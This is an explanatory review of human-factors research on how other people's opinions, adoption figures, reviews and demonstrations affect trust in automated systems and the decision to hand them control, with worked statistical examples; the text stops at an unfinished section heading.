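# How indirect information about an automated system shapes trust and the handing over of control

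## What do trust, reliance and control allocation mean, and what counts as indirect information?

A dispatcher who sends cars across a large city has just been given a new route planner. She can plot each route on the map herself in manual mode or let the planner plot it in automatic mode. The first car is waiting, and she has never seen the planner work, so she has only two reports to help her choose a mode. A colleague at another depot thinks the planner is useless, while the maker claims in a leaflet that it finds the fastest route nine times in ten. A driver whose new car can steer itself on the motorway faces much the same choice.

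Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have treated such decisions as a matter of trust for about forty years. In *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, a study in which students acted as dispatchers with a map of London, de Vries and Midden noted that most of this research looked at what people learn from using a machine, especially from its visible mistakes. The dispatcher makes her first choice before she has any such experience, so she relies on what others have told her. Whether what they said had an effect depends on whether one measures her opinion of the planner, the routes she agrees to send, or the mode she selects.

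### Trust, reliance and the choice of mode

The standard definition of trust in a machine comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. The agent can be human, but when it is a machine or a program, the attitude is called system trust. Both conditions matter, because a person who has already checked a sum doesn't need to trust it, and a student who plots routes for imaginary cars has little to lose unless the experimenter supplies a stake, as de Vries and Midden did by having students bet credits on each route.

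Many researchers who study trust between people define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and some equate it with being vulnerable. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with the other things that affect behaviour, such as workload or lack of time. They borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The dispatcher may believe that the planner picks fast routes, feel that it will serve her well, and intend to use it, but still plot routes by hand all morning because she has no time to set it up.

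Reliance is the behavior at the end of this chain, in which the user follows a system's output or leaves a task to it. Control allocation is the choice of whether the person or the machine performs the task, as in manual or automatic mode. Parasuraman and Riley refer to this choice in *Humans and Automation* when they define the "use" of automation as voluntarily switching it on or off.

An experimenter can therefore ask for a trust rating, count the recommendations that people follow, or record the mode they choose, and the three measures need not agree. The dispatcher might rate her trust in the planner at six out of seven but stay in manual mode because she thinks she is even better at choosing routes. She might send a route it proposes because she would have picked the same one, so her compliance is little evidence of trust. Or she might switch to automatic mode despite real misgivings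 because she has two ringing phones to answer.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured trust separately from several kinds of automation use. Seventeen US Army aviators completed four short trials of a simulated flight task in which they managed four jobs at once and could hand any of them to automation. They filled in a trust questionnaire after each trial, and the software logged whether they switched automation on after a prompt, whether they switched it on unprompted, and how long it ran. The trust scores predicted none of these three measures, though a study of seventeen people could easily have missed a modest link. The behavioural measures also differed from one another. Aviators followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload, whereas unprompted switching depended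 on which of the four jobs was involved.

### Trust against self-confidence

A dispatcher who trusts the planner fairly well must also consider whether she would do the job better herself. Lee and Moray built this comparison into their account of automation use in the early 1990s, based on experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant that heated juice. Participants looked after two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. In a later version, the aim was to produce as much as possible without burning the juice or having to recycle it.

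*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the 1992 experiment. Participants completed ten training trials and fifty experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked properly and dropped steeply at the two faults.

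Trust alone did not determine whether the operator or the automation ran the pumps. Lee and Moray (1994) also measured self-confidence, a user's belief in their own ability to do the task unaided. They found that people tend to use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and tend to do the task themselves when their self-confidence exceeds their trust. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016) likewise qualify the second part of this rule with "often". Lee and See report that Lee and Moray's statistical model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance, which is high for a study of human behaviour. However, the difference between trust and self-confidence explains only part of that figure, because the model also included the mode an operator had used before and each operator's standing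 bias.

The rule applies to automation that people choose to switch on. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a dissertation, distinguishes this from automation that is always present, such as a warning light, which the user can ignore but cannot hand a task to. It cites a small body of research on the first kind, in which a combination of trust and self-confidence affected the decision to use automation, but the system's accuracy did not. If that is right, hearsay about a machine has considerable scope to influence whether people use it, because hearsay acts on trust directly.

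Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, wrote the rule down as a model. The operator's preference for automatic control at step n is trust minus self-confidence:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

Trust moves towards what the operator currently believes about the machine's capability, B(n), with some random noise:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + noise

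Self-confidence follows an equation of the same form. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets the inertia. With s at 0.5, the value Gao and Lee used, an operator whose trust is 0.8 and whose belief falls to 0.4 will have a trust of 0.6 after one step and 0.5 after two, ignoring noise. The operator changes mode only when the preference passes a threshold in the other direction. Gao and Lee needed the threshold because the 24 people whose data they modelled, who worked on the later version of the plant, mostly stayed in one mode for a whole trial. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance across four conditions. Gao and Lee tuned several of its values to fit those same data, so this result shows that the model can describe what people did but doesn't show that it can predict it.

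The model's starting point matters most here. Before the first trial the operator has observed nothing, so trust and self-confidence need initial values. Gao and Lee attribute these to predisposition, earlier work, and impressions of automation picked up from other people, such as the colleague at the other depot.

What an operator is told about a system can therefore change her trust without changing who does the task. Suppose the dispatcher's confidence in her own routes is 70 out of 100. A recommendation that raises her trust in the planner from 45 to 65 would have a large effect on a questionnaire, but she would stay in manual mode. One that raises it from 68 to 73 would have a much smaller effect, but her trust would now exceed her self-confidence, so the rule would favour automatic mode. She would actually switch if her threshold is low. This example assumes that the rule holds, which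 later studies have tested.

### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

More trust is not necessarily better. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trusting the system more than its performance warrants, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is trusting it less than its performance warrants.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the planner finds the best route in 80% of cases and the dispatcher in 70%, and that she judges her own ability correctly. If she also knew the planner's accuracy, she would switch to automatic and get 80% of the routes right. But a bad review leads her to think that the planner is right only 60% of the time, so she keeps the task and gets 70% right, ten percentage points lower than with the planner. Now suppose instead that the planner is right in 60% of cases, but enthusiastic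 colleagues have convinced her that the figure is 80%. She hands the task over and gets 60% of the routes right, ten points lower than if she had done the work herself.

Miscalibrated trust does not always do harm. If the planner is right in 80% of cases and she believes it is right in 95%, she overtrusts it but still picks the mode she should have picked. (Her overtrust may cause harm later, if she stops checking.) She can also misjudge herself. If she had known the planner's 80% exactly but believed her own figure to be 85%, she would have kept the task and lost the same ten points with perfectly calibrated trust. Lee and See cite evidence of such errors from an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

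Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as the failure to use automation that would have helped. Lee and See describe real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The dispatcher misled by a review made what *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* calls an appraisal error, a wrong estimate of what the manual or the automatic option would yield. People can also fail to notice that they have a choice, or knowingly take the worse option. Better information about the machine's accuracy would do little to prevent the last error, because the person already knows which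 option is worse.

Lee and See add two further ways in which trust can fit a system well or badly, which a single percentage doesn't capture. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a machine that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 90% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If the planner is excellent at night but poor in the rush hour, a review that reads "it's good" won't help the dispatcher tell the two apart, even if it leaves her average estimate exactly right.

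This matters most where the user can decide case by case, because the aim there is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the first example, the dispatcher can be right in at most 80% of cases if she always uses the same mode. If her errors and the planner's were independent, at least one of them would be right in 94% of cases (1 − 0.2 × 0.3), so she would reach 94% if she always knew whose route to take. No real person always knows this, but information about individual cases could help her do better than 80%, which a general verdict on the machine cannot.

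The two errors also differ in how easily people discover them. Some automation can be judged only while it is running. Lee and See point out that a person who distrusts such a system does not use it, so they learn little about it and gain no reason to trust it more. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who cannot observe the automation while it is off moves back towards their initial belief. An unfairly bad review can therefore go uncorrected, whereas people at least use an overpraised planner and may discover its faults. High trust may make that discovery less likely, though, because people may monitor a machine less often once they trust it highly.

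### Direct and indirect information

Direct information is what the dispatcher learns by working with the planner, and it comes in two forms. Outcome feedback shows her whether a result was right or wrong, such as when the car arrives late or the juice burns. Process feedback shows her how the system arrives at a result, but not whether the result is any good. In de Vries and Midden's experiment, the routes on the screen were process feedback because the Dutch participants did not know London's traffic well enough to judge them. They could see that a planner kept choosing main roads, but not whether main roads were quicker.

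Indirect information is what the user is told about the system. *Assessing technology in the absence of proof*, a later set of route-planner experiments, applies the term to other people's evaluations. Statements from the maker and the system itself also count, because they too describe performance the user has not seen. Lee and See give an early example of how indirect information affects behavior. People respond more slowly to warnings when some of them prove false, but in a study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the slowing.

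Four kinds of indirect information recur in the experiments. The first is other people's opinions, which include reviews, reputation and the endorsement cue (also called consensus information), a statement of how many other users approve of a system. The second is stated performance, a figure for accuracy or confidence. The third is introductions and labels, which include briefings, product names and descriptions of what a system is for. The fourth is explanations of how a system works or why it gave a particular answer. These kinds can overlap, since gossip about a false-alarm rate is both an opinion and a performance figure, but they give the user different things to reason from.

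Lee and See hold that trust in automation has three bases: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). An accuracy figure gives information about performance, an explanation about process, and an introduction mainly about purpose. An endorsement cue implies that the system performs well without specifying the task. Trust in machines can begin with faith, whereas trust between people often begins with performance and reaches something like faith only after long acquaintance. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a high level of faith in it, before they had any record of its performance. Lee and See conclude that trust develops according to the information available and follows no fixed series of stages.

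Indirect information may or may not bring trust closer to what the system deserves. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which it treats as a judgement from cues. The judgement is accurate only if relevant cues are available and the user notices and uses them. A star rating is easy to notice but may have little to do with the task at hand. A table of error rates by time of day would be much more useful to the dispatcher, but she would have to open the manual to see it.

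Explanations are a borderline case because they often arrive during use. A manual page on how the planner weighs traffic is plainly indirect information. A note beside a route that reads "avoids roadworks on the bridge" is still a description supplied by the system, and the user has no guarantee that it matches the planner's actual calculation. But it concerns a particular route and appears while she is working, so she can check it against the map. To that extent it works as process feedback, as does a confidence figure shown with each piece of advice. An experiment that adds such messages changes both what users are told and what they can check for themselves, so a shift in trust may come from either.

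## Do other people's opinions of a system change trust in it and the choice to let it take over?

Other people's opinions are the easiest kind of indirect information to get, since a dispatcher can hear one over coffee. The experiments that test their effect most directly use route planning, the dispatcher's own task. In 2003 De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis had participants plan routes in manual or automatic mode, with credits at stake, to study how a planner's errors affect trust and the choice of mode. In the version of the task that de Vries and Midden describe, participants doubled the credits they bet on a route if it counted as faster than real-life route data and lost them if it counted as slower. The total supposedly set their pay, but everyone received the same three euros.

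The effects of visible errors are the natural baseline for judging the effects of other people's opinions. De Vries and Midden note that earlier research with visible errors, such as faults in the juice plant, found effects on reliance as well as on trust. An opinion gives the user much less information, because she cannot see what the other person saw or whether that person had a similar task. It might still change how she feels about the planner and whether she lets it plot the route.

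De Vries and Midden (2008), in *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*, tested in two experiments whether other people's opinions change trust in a system and the choice to let it take over. In the first, participants received positive or negative evaluations of a route planner, or were told that a majority or a minority of other people approved of it (an endorsement cue). The evaluations changed trust but not the choice between manual and automatic mode. The endorsement cue affected neither. In the second experiment, where no routes appeared on the screen, the endorsement cue changed both trust and mode choice.

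Information about only how many other people held a given opinion of the planner had no effect in one experiment but changed behaviour in the other. De Vries and Midden argue that participants who could watch the planner draw its routes could judge it for themselves, so other people's opinions lost their influence.

### The heuristic-systematic model

This explanation fits the heuristic-systematic model, a theory from persuasion research that Chen and Chaiken set out in 1999 and de Vries and Midden applied to system trust. The model describes how people form a judgement when several kinds of information are available and some take more effort to use than others.

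People begin with heuristic processing, in which they apply simple rules such as "the majority is always right" or "experts can be trusted". If the dispatcher hears that most drivers like the planner, she can conclude that it is probably good without looking at any routes.

That conclusion leaves her with some confidence in her judgement. The model calls the level of confidence she feels she should have the sufficiency threshold. The threshold differs from person to person, and the gap between it and her actual confidence grows when a task is important, risky or uncertain. Suppose the drivers' approval leaves her 50% sure that she has judged the planner correctly. If she is sending a parcel and feels that 40% is enough, she stops there. If she is sending an ambulance and wants to be 80% sure, the 30-point gap motivates her to turn to systematic processing, the effortful examination of everything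 available, including the routes themselves.

The simple rule does not stop working once she starts to scrutinise the routes, and the model allows the two to combine in different ways:

- **Attenuation.** What she finds contradicts the rule and weakens its effect. Most drivers dislike the planner, but its routes follow a sensible pattern, so their dislike counts for less.
- **Additivity.** What she finds agrees with the rule, and both push her judgement the same way. Most drivers dislike the planner and its routes also look haphazard, so she trusts it less than she would for either reason alone.
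- **Bias.** What she finds is ambiguous, and the rule colours how she reads it. If the planner has a good reputation, she takes a detour as a way round roadworks. If it has a bad one, she takes the same detour as a mistake.

The model can explain the 2008 experiments. Having credits at stake should make participants want more confidence in their judgement. When the routes are on the screen, participants can try to gain that confidence by studying them, so they rely less on the endorsement cue. When the routes are not shown, the cue may leave participants less sure than they want to be, but they have nothing to study, so they base their judgement almost entirely on the majority's opinion.

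The model could have explained the opposite result too. If participants did not know the streets well, as the Dutch students did not know London's, the routes were ambiguous. The bias effect would then predict that endorsement influenced how people read the routes, so that it mattered even with the routes in view. The model's prediction therefore depends on how informative participants found the routes, and an experimenter would have to measure that separately before the result could count for or against the model. De Vries and Midden themselves say that the data from their London study are not enough to validate the model.

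The model also covers only how the dispatcher comes to trust the planner. It doesn't address whether she then hands over the task, which depends on her self-confidence as well as her trust.

### Did the routes get in the way?

The best independent support for interference comes from trust ratings in the London study. There, participants rated each planner once before they saw any of its routes, when the endorsement cue was all they had. Majority approval produced much higher trust than minority approval. The test statistic, F(1, 31) = 73.8, implies that the cue accounted for about 70% of the variance in these first ratings, once stable differences between participants are set aside. The effect was far weaker after the routes had appeared. (The paper gives the number of students as 24, although most of its statistics imply 32.)

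That 70% overstates the effect of the endorsement cue. Every participant rated four planners, some with majority approval and some with minority approval, so someone who had just rated an unpopular planner could easily guess that a popular one was supposed to score higher. Still, interference predicts the drop after the routes appeared, and that drop occurred within the same participants.

Interference does not explain the other half of the first 2008 experiment as easily, because the positive and negative evaluations changed trust even though the routes were on the screen. One possible reason the routes blocked the effect of a headcount but not of an evaluation is that an evaluation describes the planner itself, while a headcount shows only that other people have reached a view. An evaluation that gave reasons would also give people something to scrutinize. This is plausible, but it means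 that the routes alone do not explain the pattern and that the strength of the message must matter as well.

A simpler explanation is that the first experiment may have had too little statistical power to reliably detect a modest effect. The evaluations changed trust, so its trust measure could detect the effect of a strong message, but endorsement may be a weaker one. Low power would also explain why the evaluations apparently did not change mode choice, because a single choice between two modes is a much cruder measure than a rating.

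A single choice between manual and automatic mode is a cruder measure of a review's effect than a trust rating, as an invented example shows. Trust and self-confidence each vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, independently of each other, and average trust is ten points below average self-confidence. A favorable review adds five points to everyone's trust. An experimenter who compares trust ratings needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. If people simply choose whichever they trust more, themselves or the planner, the same review raises the share in automatic mode from about 32% to 41%. The experimenter needs about 470 people in each group to detect that difference from one choice per person. Recording many choices from each person would help, but less so if people tend to stay in the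 mode they started in, as the operators in Gao and Lee's data mostly did.

A null result for mode choice is therefore weak evidence of no effect unless the experiment was large. The evaluations in the first experiment may well have led a few people to choose automatic mode without the test detecting it.

Taking the routes off the screen removes process feedback, and the interference explanation relies on this difference between the two experiments. But removing the routes also makes the endorsement cue the most conspicuous thing in the experiment, and participants who notice this may respond as they think the experimenter wants. It also changes the experience of using automatic mode, because people who hand over the task can no longer see what the planner has done. Either change might strengthen the effect of endorsement, even if seeing the routes doesn't interfere with it.

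A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another also do not show that the two effects differ. Suppose endorsement raised trust by 0.3 points in one experiment and 0.5 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the second effect would be statistically significant, but the difference between them would be 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.28, which could easily be due to chance. A direct test would use a single experiment that randomly assigns people to see the routes or not, and to hear of majority or minority approval, and then checks whether the effect of approval depends on seeing the routes. Later route-planner experiments, including those in *Assessing technology in the absence of proof*, examine how other people's evaluations combine with what users see during the interaction.

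Interference is a reasonable explanation for the trust results, and some evidence supports it directly. For mode choice, the evidence for interference comes from a comparison between two experiments, and low statistical power explains the same results about as well.

### Other people's use as a recommendation

A user can learn what other people do as well as what they approve of. Social psychologists call a belief about what others do a descriptive norm and a belief about what others approve of an injunctive norm. The two can differ, since many dispatchers at a depot may use the planner every day and complain about it. Endorsement cues in the route-planner studies report approval, while most experiments on "social proof", the tendency to take other people's behaviour as evidence of what is sensible, report use.

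Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, measured use directly by letting participants pay for an algorithm's help with timed mazes, which they solved for money. Participants knew the help was imperfect. The experimenters varied what participants learned about the algorithm before deciding. Information about other people's earlier adoption had a larger effect on whether participants bought the help than information about the algorithm's accuracy did.

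This result is surprising because accuracy seems to be what a buyer should want to know, but the comparison holds only for the figures that participants saw. News that 90% of people bought the help might well outweigh an accuracy of 70%, while an accuracy of 99% might outweigh the news that 55% of people bought it. To show that people generally care more about adoption than accuracy, a study would have to vary both figures over a wide range.

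Alexander and colleagues also recorded bodily signs of mental effort while participants worked on the mazes. People who adopted the algorithm without any information about it were less engaged in the task and did worse. Those who adopted it after learning about other people's use were more engaged and did better. They suggest that such information gives people a reason to monitor the algorithm. If so, that is welcome, since one might expect people to check a popular system less. However, participants chose whether to adopt the algorithm, so the adopters in the two conditions may have differed from the start.

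A later experiment shows how large the effect of other people's use can be. Judek (2023), in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, asked 254 people recruited online to forecast a share price over ten periods. They could see the price of a related share that closely tracked it. Before forecasting, each person chose once whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a "forecasting computer", a simple regression that predicted one price from the other. Everyone learned that the computer had been within 10% of the true price six times out of ten. Half were also told that few earlier participants had used it, and the other half that most had.

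Of those who heard about high adoption, 65.4% chose the computer, compared with 52.0% of those who heard about low adoption (p = 0.030). The study measured use with real money at stake, though the maximum bonus was only $1.67. Judek did not ask participants how much they trusted the computer, so we can't tell whether they came to think better of it or preferred to go along with the majority.

The difference of 13 percentage points is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 25 points. Women chose the computer more often than men under both messages, and by chance the high-adoption group had more women (71) than the low-adoption group (57). Reweighting the published figures to give both groups the same mix of men and women shrinks the difference to about 11 points and raises the p-value to about 0.07. The effect is probably real, because it points the same way for both sexes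 and agrees with the maze experiment, but this study alone does not establish it firmly.

Judek also reports that women accounted for most of the effect. Their use of the computer rose from 61.4% to 76.1%, while men's rose from 44.3% to 51.8%. With groups this small, chance could easily produce the seven-point difference between these increases, so it is weak evidence that women respond more to what others do.

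The computer was clearly the better choice in this task. Its forecasts missed the true price by 8.6% on average, while people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 18.5%. People who used the computer earned a bonus of 83 cents, compared with 51 cents for those who relied on themselves. Hearing that many others used the computer therefore moved people towards the better option, while hearing that few did moved people away from it and cost each person who was put off about 32 cents.

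The adoption figures gave users almost no evidence of the computer's accuracy, because they reflected the habits of a very small group. Judek got them from a preliminary survey of 29 people, whom he divided by how much they liked engaging with technology. In the half that liked it more, 35.7% had used the computer, compared with 71.4% in the other half. (These percentages correspond to 5 and 10 people out of 14.) Both figures were true and described the same algorithm doing the same task.

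Judek's figures suggest that herding, in which people follow the crowd and so add to the crowd that others hear about, is too weak to perpetuate a chance reputation. The two messages differed by about 36 percentage points in reported adoption, and actual adoption differed by 13, so each extra point of reported adoption raised actual adoption by about 0.37 points. If this relation holds between the two reported levels and each new group of users hears the true adoption rate of the last group, a computer that starts with 36% adoption would go to 52%, then 58%, then 60%, and settle at around 62%. One that starts at 71% would come down to the same level. The gap would close as long as the effect is below 1 point per point reported, and the top of the confidence interval is about 0.7. Reputations would last longer where users keep hearing an old figure, as they may with reviews that stay online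 for years.

Participants in both of these experiments decided before they had seen the algorithm do anything, which matters for the interference explanation. The maze solvers chose whether to buy help before they began, and the forecasters chose before making any forecasts. In this respect, both experiments are more like the second route-planner experiment, where endorsement changed mode choice, than the first, where it did not. This fits the idea that other people's views count most when users have nothing of their own to judge by. But neither the maze experiment nor the forecasting experiment tests this idea, because neither had a condition in which people saw the algorithm at work before choosing.

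### Regret and the safety of doing what others do

Other people's behaviour may also affect whether someone uses a system, for reasons that have little to do with trust. A decision that turns out badly is easier to live with if everyone else would have made it too. Bogard and Shu made this argument in 2022 about algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they outperform people. They proposed that people avoid algorithms because using one often feels like a departure from normal practice that they would regret if things went wrong.

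Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, repeated part of that work using an office scenario with an AI tool. The 245 participants, all UK residents, imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis and can ask either a senior analyst or a tool such as ChatGPT. The new employee sees whether colleagues (or, in some versions, the boss) usually consult the analyst or the AI tool. Participants then read which of the two they had chosen and that the client was disappointed with the report, and rated their regret on a five-point scale.

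The study measured opinions at some distance from real decisions, since no participant chose whether to use AI or lost anything as a result. It can show how bad people expect to feel after each choice, which may influence what they would choose.

When asking the analyst was normal practice, average regret was about 4.3 for people who had used the AI tool and 3.2 for people who had asked the analyst. When using the AI tool was normal practice, the figures were about 3.9 and 3.3. Making AI use the norm thus cut the extra regret attached to it from about 1.1 points to 0.65, almost entirely by reducing regret among people who had used the tool. Regret among people who had asked the analyst hardly rose, even though they had gone against the norm.

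Kornowicz and colleagues present this as support for two hypotheses, that breaking a norm increases regret and that an AI-favouring norm reduces the regret of using AI. These are nearly the same finding, because a choice breaks the norm exactly when the person used a different tool from the one others use, so both tests rely on almost the same comparison between the four groups. Whether participants had observed the boss or their colleagues made no significant difference.

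The result partly replicates earlier work by Bogard and Shu. As Kornowicz and colleagues describe that work, a norm could reverse the preference. When the algorithm was the normal choice, people regretted using it less than using a human. In the 2025 experiment, the norm weakened the aversion but did not reverse it, and using AI affected regret more than three times as much as breaking the norm did. The earlier experiments involved medicine and sports betting, where a bad outcome may matter more, and some of them measured regret with one question instead of five. Either difference could explain the gap, as could a change in how people see AI tools between the two studies.

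The participants' written answers suggest another reason for preferring a human. Those who had asked the analyst in an office that normally used AI often blamed the analyst, and people generally blamed the technology less than they blamed a person. An analyst who gives poor advice shares responsibility for the report, while a new employee who relied on ChatGPT is more or less solely responsible for it. If everyone else in the office uses ChatGPT, the employee can at least say so in their defence. News of widespread adoption could therefore lead people to hand work to a system that they trust no more than before. The opposite happened in the first route-planner experiment, where trust changed but the choice of mode did not.

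## What happens when second-hand information meets the user's own experience?

The maze solvers and the share-price forecasters chose before they had seen an algorithm do anything. The dispatcher does this only for her first car. By noon she has watched the planner draw thirty routes, and she can weigh what she has seen against her colleague's verdict. If experience always quickly outweighed second-hand information, a misleading review would matter little, because it would distort only a few early choices. The experiments suggest that the effect of such information often does fade quickly, but not always, and much depends on what the user can see while using the system.

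### When users see the routes but not the results

The four route planners in de Vries and Midden's London study looked identical but supposedly used different algorithms. Most people endorsed two of them, and only a minority endorsed the other two. In each pair, one planner consistently favoured main roads and the other picked at random from a set of alternative routes. Participants rated each planner on a seven-point scale before and after using it.

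Endorsement accounted for about 70% of the variance in trust before use (F = 73.8) but only about 14% afterwards (F = 5.1, p = 0.03). Where the routes were consistent, the effect of endorsement disappeared after use. Average trust in these planners hardly changed, so those with majority backing must have lost about as much trust as the others gained. Where the routes were random, trust fell overall, but planners with majority backing were still trusted more than the others.

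The contrast relies on two separate tests of whether the effect of endorsement shrank, one for consistent routes (F = 25.5) and one for random routes (F = 2.9, not significant). De Vries and Midden do not report a direct comparison of the two. If both estimates are equally noisy and independent, the effect shrank more with consistent routes by about 2.4 standard errors, so the difference is probably real. The test for random routes is the only one that fits the stated 24 participants rather than 32, so it may leave out a quarter of the sample or contain a misprint.

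De Vries and Midden suggest that people who notice a recurring pattern assume there is a reason for it. If the planner's routes keep avoiding the same district, the dispatcher may suppose that they account for heavy traffic there. If the routes are random, she has no pattern to interpret, so she relies on what other people think of the planner.

The trouble is that a planner with a consistent pattern may be consistently slow. The participants, who could not judge the routes, dropped other people's opinions in favour of something that may have been even less informative. (The paper does not make clear whether they saw their credits rise or fall after each route. If they did, they had some outcome feedback as well.)

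De Vries, van den Berg and Midden report three further experiments on this question in *Assessing technology in the absence of proof*. They measured trust with rating scales and with the credits that participants staked on the outcome. The stakes are a useful check on the ratings, because a participant who wants to please the experimenter risks nothing by giving a high rating, but she could lose credits by betting heavily on a planner she doubts.

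In Study 1, the effect of endorsement depended on whether process feedback was present. The 2008 work on mode choice lacked this comparison within a single experiment, although Study 1 concerns trust and not the choice between manual and automatic. Study 2 repeated the London pattern, in which only consistent routes outweighed endorsement. Study 3 varied face validity, which is how sensible something looks. Participants trusted routes with high face validity more than odd-looking ones, and the effects of consistency were largely the same for both.

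Face validity is a better guide than consistency when routes that look sensible also tend to be good, as they might for a dispatcher in her own city. But appearances can also mislead. A route straight to the destination may meet every red light, and a loop around the ring road may be fastest even though it looks absurd. De Vries and colleagues conclude that systems should let novices make inferences about their inner workings, because this may foster initial trust. However, the accuracy of that trust depends on the accuracy of the inferences.

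### How much a report should weigh against a track record

Once users can see whether results are right or wrong, we can calculate how fast a report should lose its influence. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain belief about a success rate with two numbers, α and β. These act like counts of successes and failures, so each new success adds one to α and each new failure adds one to β. The average belief is α / (α + β).

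Suppose two dispatchers start work with the same planner. One has heard a good report and starts at α = 8 and β = 2, as if she had already seen eight successes and two failures. Her trust is 0.80. The other has heard a bad report and starts at α = 2 and β = 8, with a trust of 0.20. The planner then gets half of its routes right.

| | Trust after a good report | Trust after a bad report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
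| Before use | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After 5 successes in 10 trials | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| After 50 successes in 100 trials | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The gap never quite closes, but it shrinks in a regular way. If a report counts for as much as m trials, then after n real trials it keeps this share of its original effect:

m / (m + n)

Here m is 10, so the reports have lost half their effect after ten trials. An experimenter who knows how far the gap has closed after a given number of trials can use the formula to estimate m, the number of first-hand observations the report was worth to the people who heard it.

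*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) applies this scheme to people who work with a robot, with one change. A success adds wˢ to α and a failure adds wᶠ to β, and both amounts can differ from person to person. A failure can therefore count for more than a success. This also makes m relative, because giving the report less weight has the same effect on how fast the gap closes as giving experience more.

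### A robot that works for three weeks

In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) gave 110 participants both reports and a long run of experience. Participants imagined going on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Before departure, they watched a clip in which the robot prepared the food properly or botched it, and they read enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. Each day they then chose between a jungle trip, with videos and interesting facts, and a dull car ride to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant was in the jungle on those days.

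Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.0 before departure. It rose to 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8 after the first, second and third weeks, then fell to 3.4 after the failures. The number of checks dropped from 3.2 in the first week to 2.6 in the second and 2.3 in the third, and rose only to 2.6 in the fourth week, when the failures occurred. Of the 110 cats, 64 died. Each cat could survive two and a half days without food, so a check every second day would have saved it.

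Before departure, good reviews raised trust from 4.7 to 5.3, but the difference was gone a week later. The clip had a much larger effect. Initial trust averaged 6.5 after a good demonstration and 3.5 after a bad one, and a week later the averages were 7.6 and 6.8.

The reviews seem to have lost most of their influence before the trip began. On a single question asked after each item, participants gave the robot 4.35 out of 7 after good reviews and 2.40 after bad ones, a difference of about a third of the scale. In the longer questionnaire before departure, when they had seen both the reviews and the clip, the reviews shifted trust by only 6% of the scale and the clip by 30%. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. But a demonstration is closer to first-hand experience than a review, because the viewer sees the robot at work, and it apparently outweighed the reviews much as consistent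 routes outweighed endorsement. People do not seem to expect this. When Ullrich and colleagues asked 186 others to rank what matters for trusting a robot, reputation ranked slightly ahead of demonstration.

The clip counted for about as much as one check. Participants saw the feeding results only on days when they checked, so they made about three observations in the first week. During that week the gap between the two clips shrank from 3.0 points to 0.8, which makes m, the number of observations the clip was worth, a little over 1. With that value of m, the gap should have been just under 0.4 by the end of the third week, after about eight checks, but it was 0.9. Measurement error could explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.6.

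The fourth week fits the Beta scheme less well. After the robot failed, participants who had read good reviews trusted it less (2.98) than those who had read bad ones (3.87). In the scheme, a better report always leaves trust higher when the evidence is the same. The obvious explanation is disappointment, since a failure may damage trust more after good reviews. However, participants chose when to check, so they did not all see quite the same evidence of the failures.

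Ullrich and colleagues conclude that people "largely neglected" reviews and demonstration, or that the two had only a temporary effect. This is fair for trust ratings but goes a little too far for behaviour. The effect of reviews on the number of checks was just short of significance (F = 3.84, p ≈ 0.053). The estimate for the cats is also imprecise. They died in 61% of cases after good reviews and 55% after bad ones, but with groups of about 55 people, the true difference could plausibly lie between 12 percentage points fewer deaths after good reviews and 24 points more.

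### A reputation that disappears at once

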